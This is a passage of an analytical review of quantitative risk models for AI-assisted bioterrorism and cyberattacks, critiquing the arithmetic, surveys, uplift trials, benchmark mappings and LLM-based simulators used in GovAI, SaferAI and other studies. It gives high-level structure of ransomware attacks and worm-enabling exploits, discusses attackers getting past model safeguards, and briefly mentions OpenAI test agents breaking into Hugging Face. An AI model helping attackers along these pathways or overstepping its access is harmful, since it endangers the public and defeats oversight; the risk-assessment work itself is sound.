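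He kept O the same even though the second test is about planning an attack. He reasoned that without AI, the few graduates who succeed in the laboratory are unusually capable and would also be good at avoiding detection. With AI, more ordinary people would get that far, and he assumed that their weaker planning would roughly cancel the help they got from the system. This is plausible, but it means that a developer would get the same numbers for a model that passed only the laboratory test as for one that passed both.

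### Multiplying it through

In the table's scenario without AI, there are about 0.006 capable attackers a year among PhDs, 0.0016 among science graduates and 0.0005 among everyone else. Multiplying the total of 0.0081 by the 20% chance of an epidemic gives an annual risk of 0.16%. In the AI scenario, the figures for the three groups are 0.012, 0.034 and 0.010, and the annual risk is 1.1%. PhDs' share of the risk falls from about three-quarters to about a fifth.

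| Result | Product of the point values | Righetti's result (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| People able to attack, without AI | 124,000 | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) |
| People able to attack, with AI | 1.13 million | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, without AI | 0.16% | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, with AI | 1.1% | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
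| Expected deaths a year, without AI | 4,100 | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, with AI | 28,000 | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The probabilities agree well with Righetti's, but the products for deaths are twice his results. The most likely reason is that he mixed medians and means. He reported the median of his Monte Carlo simulation, which is the middle result when all the runs are put in order, but his figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic is a mean. With a range from 100,000 to 10 million and the lopsided (lognormal) curve he used for D, the median is 1 million and the mean is about 2.7 million.

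This matters because "expected deaths" should be a mean. Righetti's instructions to the people who reviewed his model give the example of an epidemic with a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The mean is just over 1 million deaths (the instructions say 1.4 million), and the worst case accounts for about 96% of it. If his final results also follow a lognormal curve, the ranges he gives imply means of about 8,000 deaths a year without AI and 58,000 with it. The marginal risk would then be around 50,000 deaths a year, not the 12,000 he reports.

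There are also smaller inconsistencies. The tables describe O as the share of people whom the authorities would catch or stop, but the calculation uses it as the share who succeed. For the two less expert groups, O is 26% in the main tables, 33% in the executive summary and 50% in one passage of the text. Using 50% raises the baseline only from 0.16% to 0.20%, but it raises the AI scenario from 1.1% to 2.0%, because these groups account for most of the risk in that scenario.

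Only part of the increase comes from the laboratory trial. If L for science graduates rises to 11% and nothing else changes, the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.16% to 0.47%, which is about a third of the full increase. The rest comes from Righetti's judgements about PhDs, people without science degrees and how many more people would try. These are reasonable guesses, but a developer whose trial gave exactly the threshold result would still have no evidence for them.

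Interactions between the inputs can be larger still. In his simulations, the median stays below 10,000 deaths a year if only graduates' laboratory success is raised to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their R is raised to 1 per million. If both are raised, the median exceeds 100,000.

In a second scenario, AI or another tool also helps to find new viruses. Righetti raised E to 30% and D to 10 million, and reported a 1.3% annual chance of an epidemic and 52,000 deaths a year. Multiplying the point values gives about 170,000 deaths a year, more than three times his result. One would expect mixing means and medians to produce this wider gap, since the range for D now extends to 100 million and is even more lopsided.

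### How many people would try

Of the six inputs, R has the weakest evidence, and the risk is proportional to R. The Department of Homeland Security's 2006 event tree had a similar weakness because it also depended on guesses about what terrorists would choose.

Righetti looked for comparable kinds of violence, including plots to assassinate American presidents. In the main text he counts 32 plots per 400 million person-years (a person-year is one person living for one year). In the appendix he divides the same 32 plots by the adult population since the Second World War and gets one plot per 400 million person-years. The appendix figure is right, because about 175 million adults over nearly 80 years make about 14 billion person-years. So this comparison supports an R of about 0.0025 per million, rather than the 0.1 he infers from it in the main text. He also concludes in the appendix that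 about one person in a billion would seriously attempt such an attack in a given year, which is 30 times lower than the rate the model uses for science graduates.

If R were 30 times lower for every group, the baseline chance of an epidemic would fall from 0.15% to 0.005% a year. But public records probably miss many plots. Some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people trying to use ricin, a poison, was more than 30 times the number of public cases in the United States. Intelligence agencies may know more, but without their records it's hard to say whether the model's value for R is too high.

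The relative increase is more robust. AI would still raise the risk about sevenfold in the main scenario even if E and D were wrong and R were wrong by the same factor in every group. But as with Gryphon's comparison of altered and natural viruses, the ratio alone can't show whether the added risk is acceptable.

Righetti judged from the absolute figures that 12,000 extra deaths a year would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which includes thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He valued each death at $8.75 million, based on US government guidance, for a total cost of about $100bn. The number of deaths clearly qualifies, but the dollar figure depends on the value assigned to each death. At $3 million per death, a figure he also considers for a worldwide estimate, the cost would be $36bn.

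### Eleven reviewers

In March and April 2025, Righetti asked six specialists and five "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, to replace his inputs with their own. The specialists included Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific and Kathleen Vogel, who has written about whether the biological threat is real or exaggerated. The median reviewer put the annual chance of an epidemic at 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it (90% range 0.1% to 3.3%). With AI, expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year (550 to 250,000).

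The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates and reasons. Some of their individual ranges didn't overlap. Their comments help to explain why their estimates were lower than his. Three reviewers thought it too speculative to raise R in the AI scenario, and leaving it at its baseline value lowers the product of his point values from 1.1% to 0.7%.

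The six specialists' answers also show a problem with reporting medians. Their median chance of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median for deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Each median was taken separately and may reflect different people's answers, so the difference of 2,000 deaths may not match any specialist's estimate of the marginal risk. A median estimate of the marginal risk would require subtracting each specialist's baseline from their AI estimate and then taking the median of the differences.

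The web summary of GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives figures closer to the reviewers' than to the full report's. It says the annual chance would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 deaths a year.

### The 2025 forecasting survey

The survey that Righetti drew on also asked about the total risk directly. The 46 specialists and 22 forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without conditions and then assuming that AI had reached various abilities by early 2026. The median specialist's estimate was 0.3% without conditions and 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment.

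| Estimate | Events counted | Baseline | With the AI ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Lone attackers, more than 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| His 11 reviewers | Lone attackers, more than 10,000 deaths | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Median specialist in the survey | Any human cause, more than 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The survey includes accidents and attacks by states or large groups, which would make its figures higher than Righetti's, but it leaves out smaller epidemics, which would make them lower. The two estimates are also based on different AI abilities. Righetti says he didn't know the survey's 0.3% figure when he made his own estimate, but he had used the survey's answers to set some of his inputs, so the similar results are not independent.

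Most respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. According to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team by April 2025. The institute thinks AI had probably reached another of the hypothetical abilities as well.

Taken literally, the specialists' answers imply that their forecast for 2028 should then have risen from 0.3% to about 1.5%. But somebody who expects an ability in the 2030s probably imagines it arriving along with many others, such as robots that can do laboratory work or AI that can teach manual skills. If it arrives early and alone, that person could reasonably conclude either that the danger is closer than they thought or that the test measures less than they thought. The institute emphasises the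 first reading, but the survey can't show which is correct.

Respondents also seem to have found it hard to tell the scenarios apart. The median specialist put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 1.5% if AI matched virologists on a written test. With 46 specialists, the gap may be noise, but one would expect the first risk to be much higher, because making the virus is much closer to an actual attack. Righetti's point values would give 3.6% if 50% of science graduates, instead of 11%, succeeded in the laboratory in his AI scenario.

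The respondents were more optimistic about safeguards. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make the virus, the specialists' median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting round their models' restrictions and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. That drop reverses about nine-tenths of the increase. The lower estimate assumes that the safeguards work, which is difficult to guarantee for a model whose weights anyone can download and modify.

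It won't be clear soon which of these forecasts is right, because even at an annual risk of 1.5%, there is an 86% chance of no such epidemic in ten years. At 0.3% a year, that chance is 97%.

### A trial with novices

Researchers can measure laboratory success much sooner. In the largest public trial of its kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Earlier hands-on studies were short or involved ten people or fewer. The team registered its plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results.

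About four participants with AI (5.2%) completed the workflow, compared with about five without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7. The trial therefore found no measurable uplift, and the 10-point rise in Righetti's scenario lies just outside the interval.

Even a smaller rise would matter, because in his model a 7-point rise in science graduates' laboratory success rate would add about 0.2 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic, more than the baseline of 0.16%. Researchers would need a larger trial to rule out a rise of that size, but the one Righetti proposed is smaller, with 100 science graduates who each have three months to make the virus. If half of them had advanced AI, a rise in the success rate from 1% to 11% would mean five or six successes in that group and perhaps one or none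 in the other, so chance could easily hide or exaggerate the effect.

The group without AI had a 6.6% success rate, higher than both Righetti's 1% estimate for science graduates and the 4% at the top of his range. Putting 6.6% into the model would raise its no-AI baseline from 0.16% to 0.34%. That probably overstates the danger, since the tasks only approximate the real process and a trial participant may persist longer than a would-be attacker working alone. But a trial can raise the estimated total risk even when it finds no marginal risk from AI.

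The trial also helps answer the question the survey left open. By the time of the trial, AI had matched leading virologists on the written test, but models from the same period did not measurably help novices with lab work. At least for that generation of models, the test score seems to have been a poor guide to what novices could do in the lab.

This finding may not last, because it applies to mid-2025 models used by people who may not have known how to get the most from them, and developers have since released more capable models. Righetti imagined systems that watch a user through a camera and correct mistakes as they happen, which could help with the manual skills that written advice doesn't teach. A developer deciding whether to release a model in late 2026 can use the 6.6% figure as evidence about unaided novices, but would need a new trial to replace the 5.2% figure.

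Even a new trial with novices would help estimate only one of the six inputs, and only for the less expert groups. Biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk in Righetti's model. If AI doubled their laboratory success, as he assumes, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise by 0.12 percentage points even if AI gave novices no help.

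## Estimating AI-enabled cyberattacks, 2025 to 2026

Ransomware attacks happen every day, so modellers of cyberattacks should have much more data than Righetti, who had to guess how many people would try to start an epidemic because hardly anyone has tried. In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published models of nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The team presented the models as a first attempt, as WASH-1400 had been for reactors, and advised against using the exact figures for decisions.

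The method has six steps. SaferAI chooses a set of attack scenarios, splits each into factors and estimates a baseline without AI. It then picks test scores that indicate what an AI system can do, asks experts how a system with those scores would change each factor, and combines the answers using Monte Carlo simulation.

### Choosing nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. With advice from four security experts, they cut these to nine by dropping near-duplicates, unrealistic pairings such as hobbyists attacking power grids, and attacks where they expected AI to make little difference.

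| Attacker | Attack | Modelled effect of late-2025 AI on annual losses |
|---|---|---|
| One amateur | Invoice fraud against smaller firms | Largest relative increase |
| One to three criminals | Data theft and extortion | Increase |
| One to three criminals | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Increase |
| About ten professionals | Overloading online services | Increase |
| About ten professionals | Ransomware against small firms | Increase |
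| About ten professionals | Ransomware against large firms | Decrease |
| A leading state-level hacking unit | Blackout at a regional power company | Increase |
| A leading state-level hacking unit | Blackout at a multi-state power company | Increase |
| A top unit of a major power | Espionage against a weapons maker | Decrease |

AI raises losses in seven of the nine models, but the team had already dropped the attacks where AI seemed unlikely to help, so this doesn't show that AI raises losses in most kinds of cybercrime. A developer also couldn't add up the nine to get the total effect of a release, because the team had to define each scenario narrowly to estimate it at all, and most cybercrime falls outside the nine scenarios.

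### The baseline for small firms

In the scenario the team worked out in most detail, a criminal group of about ten people with around $1m in resources steals and locks the files of a company with 75 to 250 employees, hoping for a ransom of about $100,000.

To count these groups, the team started from an estimated 700 "affiliates", gangs that use ransomware supplied by larger criminal organisations. It assumed about 200 had the right size and skill. Of these, 40% would attack firms of this size, 40% of those would both steal and lock files, and 29% of that smaller group would get in by the route the scenario covers. That leaves about 10 groups, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

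Some of these percentages come from industry surveys with conflicting results. The second 40% is the share of attacks that involved a second form of extortion in one survey, while other sources found stolen data in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases. Using 83% would give 19 groups and nearly double the baseline, even though the number of actual crimes would be the same.

To estimate attempts per group, the team assumed that six of the ten members carry out attacks and that an average attempt takes one person about five days. That allows six attempts a week. The team halved this to about 150 a year because so small a group would struggle to manage that many. Estimating from past victim counts gave 350 a year, and the team settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

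The table shows the six steps that the experts later reconsidered. The team didn't ask them about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time.

| Step | Chance of success without AI | Attempts still going |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% | 60% |
| Run the group's software there | 50% | 30% |
| Gain wider permissions | 70% | 21% |
| Reach other computers | 65% | 14% |
| Lock the files | 80% | 11% |
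| Get paid | about 30% | 3.3% |

With 10 groups making 200 attempts each, about 220 firms a year would have their files locked and 66 would pay. At $100,000 each, the ransoms would total $6.6m a year, excluding recovery costs. Including the steps that rarely fail would lower this estimate somewhat. The ranges for the number of groups and attempts matter much more, since 40 groups making 500 attempts each would make 267 times as many attempts as 1 group making 75.

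SaferAI charts its main results as multiples of the baseline rather than dollar totals, and describes them as illustrative. That is sensible given how wide the ranges are, but as with Gryphon's ratios, a developer would still need absolute figures to apply a limit on harm.

### From a test score to a probability

The team reviewed more than 20 security benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and kept two. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The team used BountyBench for steps that depend on finding and using flaws in working systems, and Cybench for steps that need cryptography or creative use of tools.

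Neither benchmark tests fraud or negotiation, so experts had to infer from a system's programming ability whether it would also get more victims to pay. One objection they raised was that developers increasingly train systems on technical problems, so a system that programs better doesn't necessarily negotiate better.

The experts estimated each factor for about five levels of AI ability, each defined by the hardest task the system could solve, so a developer can look up the estimates for its own system's score. These levels require a single order of difficulty, but real systems don't solve tasks in order. In the best published BountyBench result the team knew of, an OpenAI system found five of the flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. The team added these ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks total no more than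 113. The first 14 total 105, so the team treated the system as able to solve those tasks and nothing harder.

The system had actually failed 12 of those 14 tasks and solved three much harder ones, so an expert who estimates what criminals could do with a system that solves tasks 1 to 14 is imagining a different system from the one tested. The human experts had also seen only five BountyBench tasks, so the team used their answers for one ranked just below 14. But *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives that task's rank as 13 in one place and 16 in another. If 16 is right, the team should have followed its own rule and used the answers for the much easier task ranked 3rd, and the human estimates for "current" AI are probably too high.

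### Nine human experts

The team approached 43 security specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of ability, and then revise them after an online workshop. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000 for this one scenario.

The experts disagreed about whether AI would bring in new groups. Some said technical skill was not the main barrier to entry, because ransomware suppliers vet their partners and one had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old, freely available ransomware, though victims might not believe an unknown gang's threats. The experts also gave reasons for their estimates of the number of attempts. They agreed that AI could save a great deal of technical work but disagreed about whether a group would want the attention that more attacks would bring.

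The experts expected systems that could solve only the easier tasks to help little with the first step, getting into a network. Some thought the chance of success at this step could approach 100% with a system that solved the hardest tasks, which would multiply the overall chance of success by at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The numbers of groups and attempts and the sizes of losses have no such limit, and the experts disagreed much more about these than about the probabilities.

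A few estimates look like mistakes. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as people unsure of an unusual view should. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some showed almost no sign of this.

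With only nine experts, each supplying a ninth of the simulation's draws, one extreme view can strongly affect the average. In a hypothetical case where eight experts think AI would double losses and the ninth thinks it would multiply them by 50, the mean multiplier is 7.3 and the median is 2. SaferAI's results from human experts are skewed in the same way, with a mean above the middle half of the distribution.

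### Simulated experts

The exercise cost $10,000 and took eight weeks per scenario, so the team did not repeat it for the other eight scenarios. Instead, the team put similar questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, and told it to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert then looked through the answers for implausible values. All but one of the AI estimates in the table of scenarios therefore rest entirely on a language model's answers, and the comparison below covers only ransomware against small firms.

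| | Simulated experts compared with human experts |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of steps | Within 6% on average, never more than 15% apart |
| Quantities, such as numbers of groups | Up to 70% lower |
| Increase in total losses | Lower, in places by more than a factor of ten |
| Spread between experts | Narrower |
| Harder test task | Sometimes a smaller effect than an easier one |

Simulated and human experts could agree on the probability of every step and still reach very different totals. If the simulated experts' estimates of the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per attack were each half the human figure, their total would be an eighth of the human one. Nobody knows the true values, so the human experts may be the ones who are wrong. But in this example, a developer who used the cheaper, simulated experts would estimate a much smaller risk only because of who answered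 the questions.

The two scenarios in which AI lowered losses also look doubtful. Part of the explanation was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But the language model also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's. For example, the baseline range for attempts per year in the first section is lopsided, with a most likely value of 2 but a mean of 3. If a simulated expert thinks AI helps attackers a little, and so raises the most likely value to 2.2 but gives a range from 1.5 to 3.5, the mean falls by 23%, to 2.3. The team recognises this effect, and the simplest remedy would be to have the same estimator set the baseline range as well.

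### Where attackers get stuck

To find the steps where attackers fail most often, SaferAI takes the negative logarithm of each step's probability and divides it by the total for all the steps. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the shares add up to 100%:

share of step i = −log pᵢ / (−log p₁ − log p₂ − … − log pₖ)

In the invented ransomware example from the first section, the negative logarithms of the three steps' probabilities are 0.69, 0.92 and 1.39, so the last step is the main bottleneck. If an AI system raises the last step's probability to 0.6, the second step becomes the main bottleneck, even though it hasn't changed.

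| Step | Probability, baseline | Share | Probability, with AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 0.5 | 23% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Take control | 0.4 | 31% | 0.4 | 43% |
| Lock the files | 0.25 | 46% | 0.6 | 24% |

SaferAI found that the bottlenecks in a cyberattack shifted in the human experts' estimates as AI systems became more capable. Getting into the network was the second-largest bottleneck both without AI and with late-2025 systems. With a system that could solve every task on both benchmarks, it mattered less, and gaining permissions and reaching other computers became relatively harder. A developer that tests only whether its system can break in could therefore miss the ability that matters most for its next release.

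SaferAI also reports that, without AI, gaining permissions was harder than reaching other computers, and that current AI reversed the order. The listed baselines don't fit this, since they give gaining permissions a 70% chance of success and reaching other computers 65%. The simulation uses averages from fitted ranges instead of best guesses, which may explain the difference, but an order that depends on that choice is too unreliable to guide spending.

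A step with a large share of the total isn't necessarily the best one to defend, either. Halving the probability of any step halves the expected losses, whether that step accounts for 46% of the total or 23%, so a defender should look for the step that is cheapest to make harder. The shares are more useful for judging how much AI could help attackers. Raising a step's probability of success from 0.25 to 1 would quadruple the number of successful attacks, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 would only double it.

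Using the same logarithms, the team divided each overall increase among the four main factors. The number of attempts per group was never the largest contributor. This is surprising for a technology that saves labour, and it depends on the simulated experts' view that police attention and a lack of infrastructure would limit the number of attempts. The baseline limit of about 150 attempts a year was also based on human staff time, so it would no longer apply if AI agents could do the work themselves.

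### Fixed defences and separate factors

In SaferAI's models, attackers' tools improve while defences stay the same. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* defends this on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, and suggests adding improved defences to the models later. Attackers may be faster at first, but a forecast for a full year needs to account for what defenders do.

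A defence can help attackers in the short term, so lowering the attackers' probabilities wouldn't be enough. When a software company publishes a patch, criminals can study it to find the flaw, and the British agencies cited by the team say that a tool to exploit it is often widely available within a week. About 10% of devices may still lack the patch after four months. Suppose AI helps companies find and patch twice as many flaws. If the share of unpatched devices stays at 10%, criminals have twice as many openings four months later. If AI also helps to install patches and the share falls to 4%, they have 20% fewer than before. A modeller would have to estimate both how quickly companies find and patch flaws and how quickly users install the patches, which small firms may be slow to do.

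The models also treat the factors as independent. In each run, the team draws all the values from one expert, so a run can reflect one person's pessimism about every factor. But the models don't link the attackers' success to their number, and this could matter a good deal. On the baseline figures, one group collects about $655,000 a year and keeps $524,000 after the ransomware supplier takes a typical 20%. If its ten members earn $30,000 each, about $220,000 remains for other costs and profit. Doubling the chance of success would raise that remainder to about $750,000. The increase would presumably attract new groups, which an expert asked separately about the number of groups might not anticipate.

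All attackers in these models have unrestricted access to the AI system. The team suggests adding a factor for the chance that they get past its safeguards, which would make the model much more useful for a release decision. If full access tripled losses but only a fifth of attackers obtained it, total losses would rise by about 40% instead of 200%. For a system whose weights anyone can download, the share of attackers with full access would be close to 100%.

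### GovAI's model of destructive worms

Ransomware against small firms is common and causes fairly small losses per attack. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) modelled a rare attack that could cost tens of billions of dollars. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, and their model covers worms that destroy or lock data. They estimate that in 2017 WannaCry caused about $1bn of damage and NotPetya about $10bn. Worse versions of either might have cost around $100bn. WannaCry stopped after seven hours because it contained an accidental off switch.

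Their model has one main bottleneck, which they call an elite exploit: a tool that takes advantage of a flaw in widely used software to give the attacker extensive control without any action by the user. The events of 2017 support this choice. That April, a group called the Shadow Brokers published such tools developed by the US National Security Agency, and within two months attackers had used them in both worms. Once the hardest part was public, other people supplied the rest. Individual hackers also regularly released large worms between 1998 and 2005, before security improved, so a lack of willing people probably does not explain why such worms are prevented today.

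GovAI, with the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed security experts and superforecasters between July 2025 and January 2026, with 17 to 21 respondents in each round. In the AI scenario, access to a leading system lets 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, develop an elite exploit in three months. By default, anyone can download the system and it has no safeguards.

| Estimate | Effect of the AI scenario |
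|---|---|
| Chance of at least one worm causing $10bn or more in 2026 (median) | Roughly tripled |
| Total expected damage from such worms in 2026 (median) | Up two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars |
| Expected annual damage from the first major worm (risk model) | Up by roughly $1bn to $10bn |

The estimates in the last row are lower partly because they count only the first attack. GovAI also asked respondents directly about total damage to check its model, since they can allow for things the formula leaves out, such as better defences. The two methods roughly agree, but this is only modest support for the model because the respondents had read an interim version of the report.

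The survey's baseline is also high compared with the past. If damage rose no more than fivefold and reached at least $10bn a year, the baseline must have been at least $2bn. WannaCry and NotPetya together average about $1.2bn a year over 2017 to 2025, even when the count starts in the worst year. The survey's baseline could still be right, because a 2% annual chance of a $100bn worm would add $2bn a year to expected damage, but much of the expected damage would then come from an event that has never happened.

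As its indicator, SaferAI used scores that already exist but relate only loosely to the steps of an attack. GovAI's test is much closer to the harm, but running it would mean recruiting a group of hackers and paying them for three months.

The survey also predates Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The median expert thought AI would reach the 25% level in 2031, and the median superforecaster said 2029. Halstead and Righetti describe Mythos as a dramatic advance in developing exploits and now call both forecasts conservative. They didn't investigate Mythos in depth, and they don't count the threshold as met because no version without strong safeguards was publicly available when they wrote. They think a freely downloadable system as capable as Mythos might meet it.

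The damage estimates don't depend directly on those dates, since respondents assumed that AI had the ability. But those who thought it was several years away may not have considered carefully how companies and governments would react if it arrived in 2026.

Respondents also compared two ways of lowering the risk. A developer could keep the system on its own servers with safeguards, or give vetted defenders four months of unrestricted access before letting everyone download it. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought each policy would reduce the risk compared with immediate open release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Some expected the safeguards to stop only less skilled attackers. Others doubted that four months was long enough, or thought the eventual open release would undo most of the benefit.

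The British figure for patches supports the doubts about timing. Even if defenders found every important flaw on the first day and companies released patches immediately, perhaps 10% of devices would still be vulnerable when the four months ended. The damage a worm could do would depend on which devices those were, and hospitals and small utilities may be among the slowest to update.

### Turning a network into a threshold

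*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a Berkeley proposal from January 2026, recommends using Bayesian networks to set limits on risk. It argues that thresholds should be quantitative, even when the numbers are uncertain, so that developers can tell when they are approaching one. A Bayesian network can combine evidence about the AI system, such as test scores, with evidence about the world.

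In an invented example, a regulator forbids any release that creates more than a 10% chance of $1bn in extra damage in a year. Analysts think there is a 30% chance that a new system has a dangerous ability, and that the chance of such damage is 15% if it does and 3% if it doesn't. Their test for the ability has a pass rate of 80% among systems that have it and 20% among systems that don't.

| Evidence | Chance that the system has the ability | Chance of $1bn in extra damage |
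|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 30% | 6.6% |
| The system fails | 10% | 4.2% |
| The system passes | 63% | 10.6% |

Under an ordinary capability threshold, a pass would trigger safeguards regardless of the likely damage. Here, a pass raises the estimated risk to just over the 10% limit, and anyone who objects can say which number they dispute. If the 15% were 14%, the risk would be just under 10% and the regulator would allow the release. The decision would therefore depend on an estimate that experts could easily put at 5% or 40%, so a regulator would need a rule for uncertain results as well as a limit.

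The structure of SaferAI's network is enough to calculate the overall chance of a successful attack, but not how success at one step changes the odds at another, so the network is not yet suited to this kind of updating. Using it for thresholds would require asking the experts to estimate the connections between steps too.

### Checking the estimates against losses

SaferAI has not tested its estimates against incident data. Its baseline for small firms is the easiest part to check, and it fits the record only loosely. The ransomware supplier LockBit had about 190 affiliates and more than 2,500 victims in four years, or about three victims per affiliate per year. The model's best guesses imply that each group locks the files of up to 22 firms a year. Both figures could be right, because groups of ten professionals are probably busier than the average affiliate and some victims never report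 an attack, but the gap is as large as many of the effects analysts want to attribute to AI.

Checking the increase from AI is harder. If AI multiplied the $6.6m in ransoms by ten, the extra $60m or so would be too small to detect in worldwide cybercrime losses, which *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* puts in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Other causes also change the figures greatly. Police disrupted LockBit in February 2024, and reported payouts to its affiliates fell from an average of about $30,000 that year to about $5,000 in 2025. The number of active ransomware groups rose by 40% in 2024, when the best AI systems still failed most Cybench tasks.

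Losses from 2026 therefore can't yet confirm or refute the estimates for ransomware. A useful test would need records of both failed and successful attacks, sorted by type of attacker and by whether the attacker used AI. Victims and criminals both have reasons to keep these records secret. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents doesn't help much either, because all nine scenarios begin with a human attacker.

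A year without a major worm would provide little evidence for or against GovAI's estimates. If the annual chance of a $10bn worm were 5% without the AI ability and 15% with it, a year without one would be 95% likely without the ability and 85% likely with it. A destructive worm traced to a lone hacker would be much stronger evidence, even if it did far less than $10bn of damage, because states were behind the recent major worms.

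## Language models as simulators of downstream effects, 2024 to 2026

SaferAI had a language model estimate probabilities for attack steps that people had already worked out. Other researchers have tried having a language model write the steps as well. Righetti's biological model covers one pathway and SaferAI's cyber models cover nine. A language model can produce hundreds of pathways in an hour, but it is difficult to work out which of them are right.

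### From an answer to its consequences

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, built a simulator that predicts what might happen if people acted on an AI system's advice. They used it to improve individual answers, but a developer could use the same process to predict the effects of releasing a whole system.

The user's prompt and the system's response form the root of a tree. A language model lists events that could follow directly from them and rates the likelihood and severity of each as low, medium or high, and its time scale as days, months or years after the start. It completes each level before listing the consequences of those events (breadth-first search). The process stops at a preset depth, or earlier if every event at the newest level has a low likelihood.

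The program then ranks the events by likelihood and severity and keeps the top few. For each event, a language model names the groups of people who would be affected and describes their likely concerns. The original system uses these concerns to rewrite its response, and the program can repeat the process on the new version.

Suppose a town council asks an AI system how to reduce traffic, and the system suggests making buses free for a year.

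| Level | Predicted event | Likelihood | Time scale | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More people take the bus | High | Days | Low |
| 1 | The council loses its fare income | High | Days | Medium |
| 2 | The council cuts evening buses to save money | Medium | Months | Medium |
| 3 | The hospital struggles to fill night shifts because cleaners can't get to work | Medium | Years | High |

The pathway starts in transport and ends in health care. The simulator might identify night-shift cleaners as an affected group and predict that they would worry about losing their jobs. The revised response could still recommend free buses, but only after the council secures money for the evening routes. The method's main attraction is that it can identify effects outside an adviser's field, such as those on the hospital, which a transport adviser might never have considered.

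The labels are much less useful for calculating risk. Each likelihood is conditional on the earlier events, as it should be, but "medium" has no fixed value. The chance that the council cuts evening buses and the hospital then runs short of staff is 9% if "medium" means 30%, and 36% if it means 60%. Forecasters are calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, but nobody can check this when the forecast is a word. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator doesn't model the uncertainty in these steps and that good probabilities would be hard to obtain.

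The stopping rule could be a bigger problem for release decisions. A language model would presumably label the annual chance of an epidemic in Righetti's model "low", and a simulator that stopped at that point would leave out the deaths the epidemic would cause.

The simulator may also miss benefits. It can identify groups that gain from an event, but the questions that follow are about their concerns and experiences, and the search is meant to find undesirable outcomes. In the bus example, it might overlook cleaner air. This matters little if the purpose is to make one answer more careful, but a developer deciding whether to release a dual-use system needs to know the benefits as well as the harms.

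### What the tests measured

Sun and colleagues first tested whether the simulator helps spot indirect harm. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, to generate 100 prompts that look harmless but could lead to harm if someone followed the advice. They report an improvement of over 20% compared with other methods. This could mean a rise from 50 correct answers to 60 if the figure is relative, or from 50 to 70 if it is in percentage points.

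A language model first wrote possible long-term consequences for each prompt, and human annotators then checked whether these led to a harm that common sense would recognise. Labelling the prompts this way probably favoured the simulator, which also works by writing out long-term consequences. Harms that the model did not list were less likely to enter the labels.

In a second set of tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o compared pairs of responses and chose a winner or declared a tie. The table shows the results against multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. This was usually the strongest rival method. Each test set had 100 prompts.

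| Test set | Vicuna with simulator: win / tie / lose | GPT-4o-mini with simulator: win / tie / lose |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 92% / 6% / 2% | 99% / 1% / 0% |
| SafeRLHF | 76% / 10% / 14% | 61% / 21% / 18% |
| WildGuardMix | 54% / 21% / 25% | 50% / 11% / 39% |

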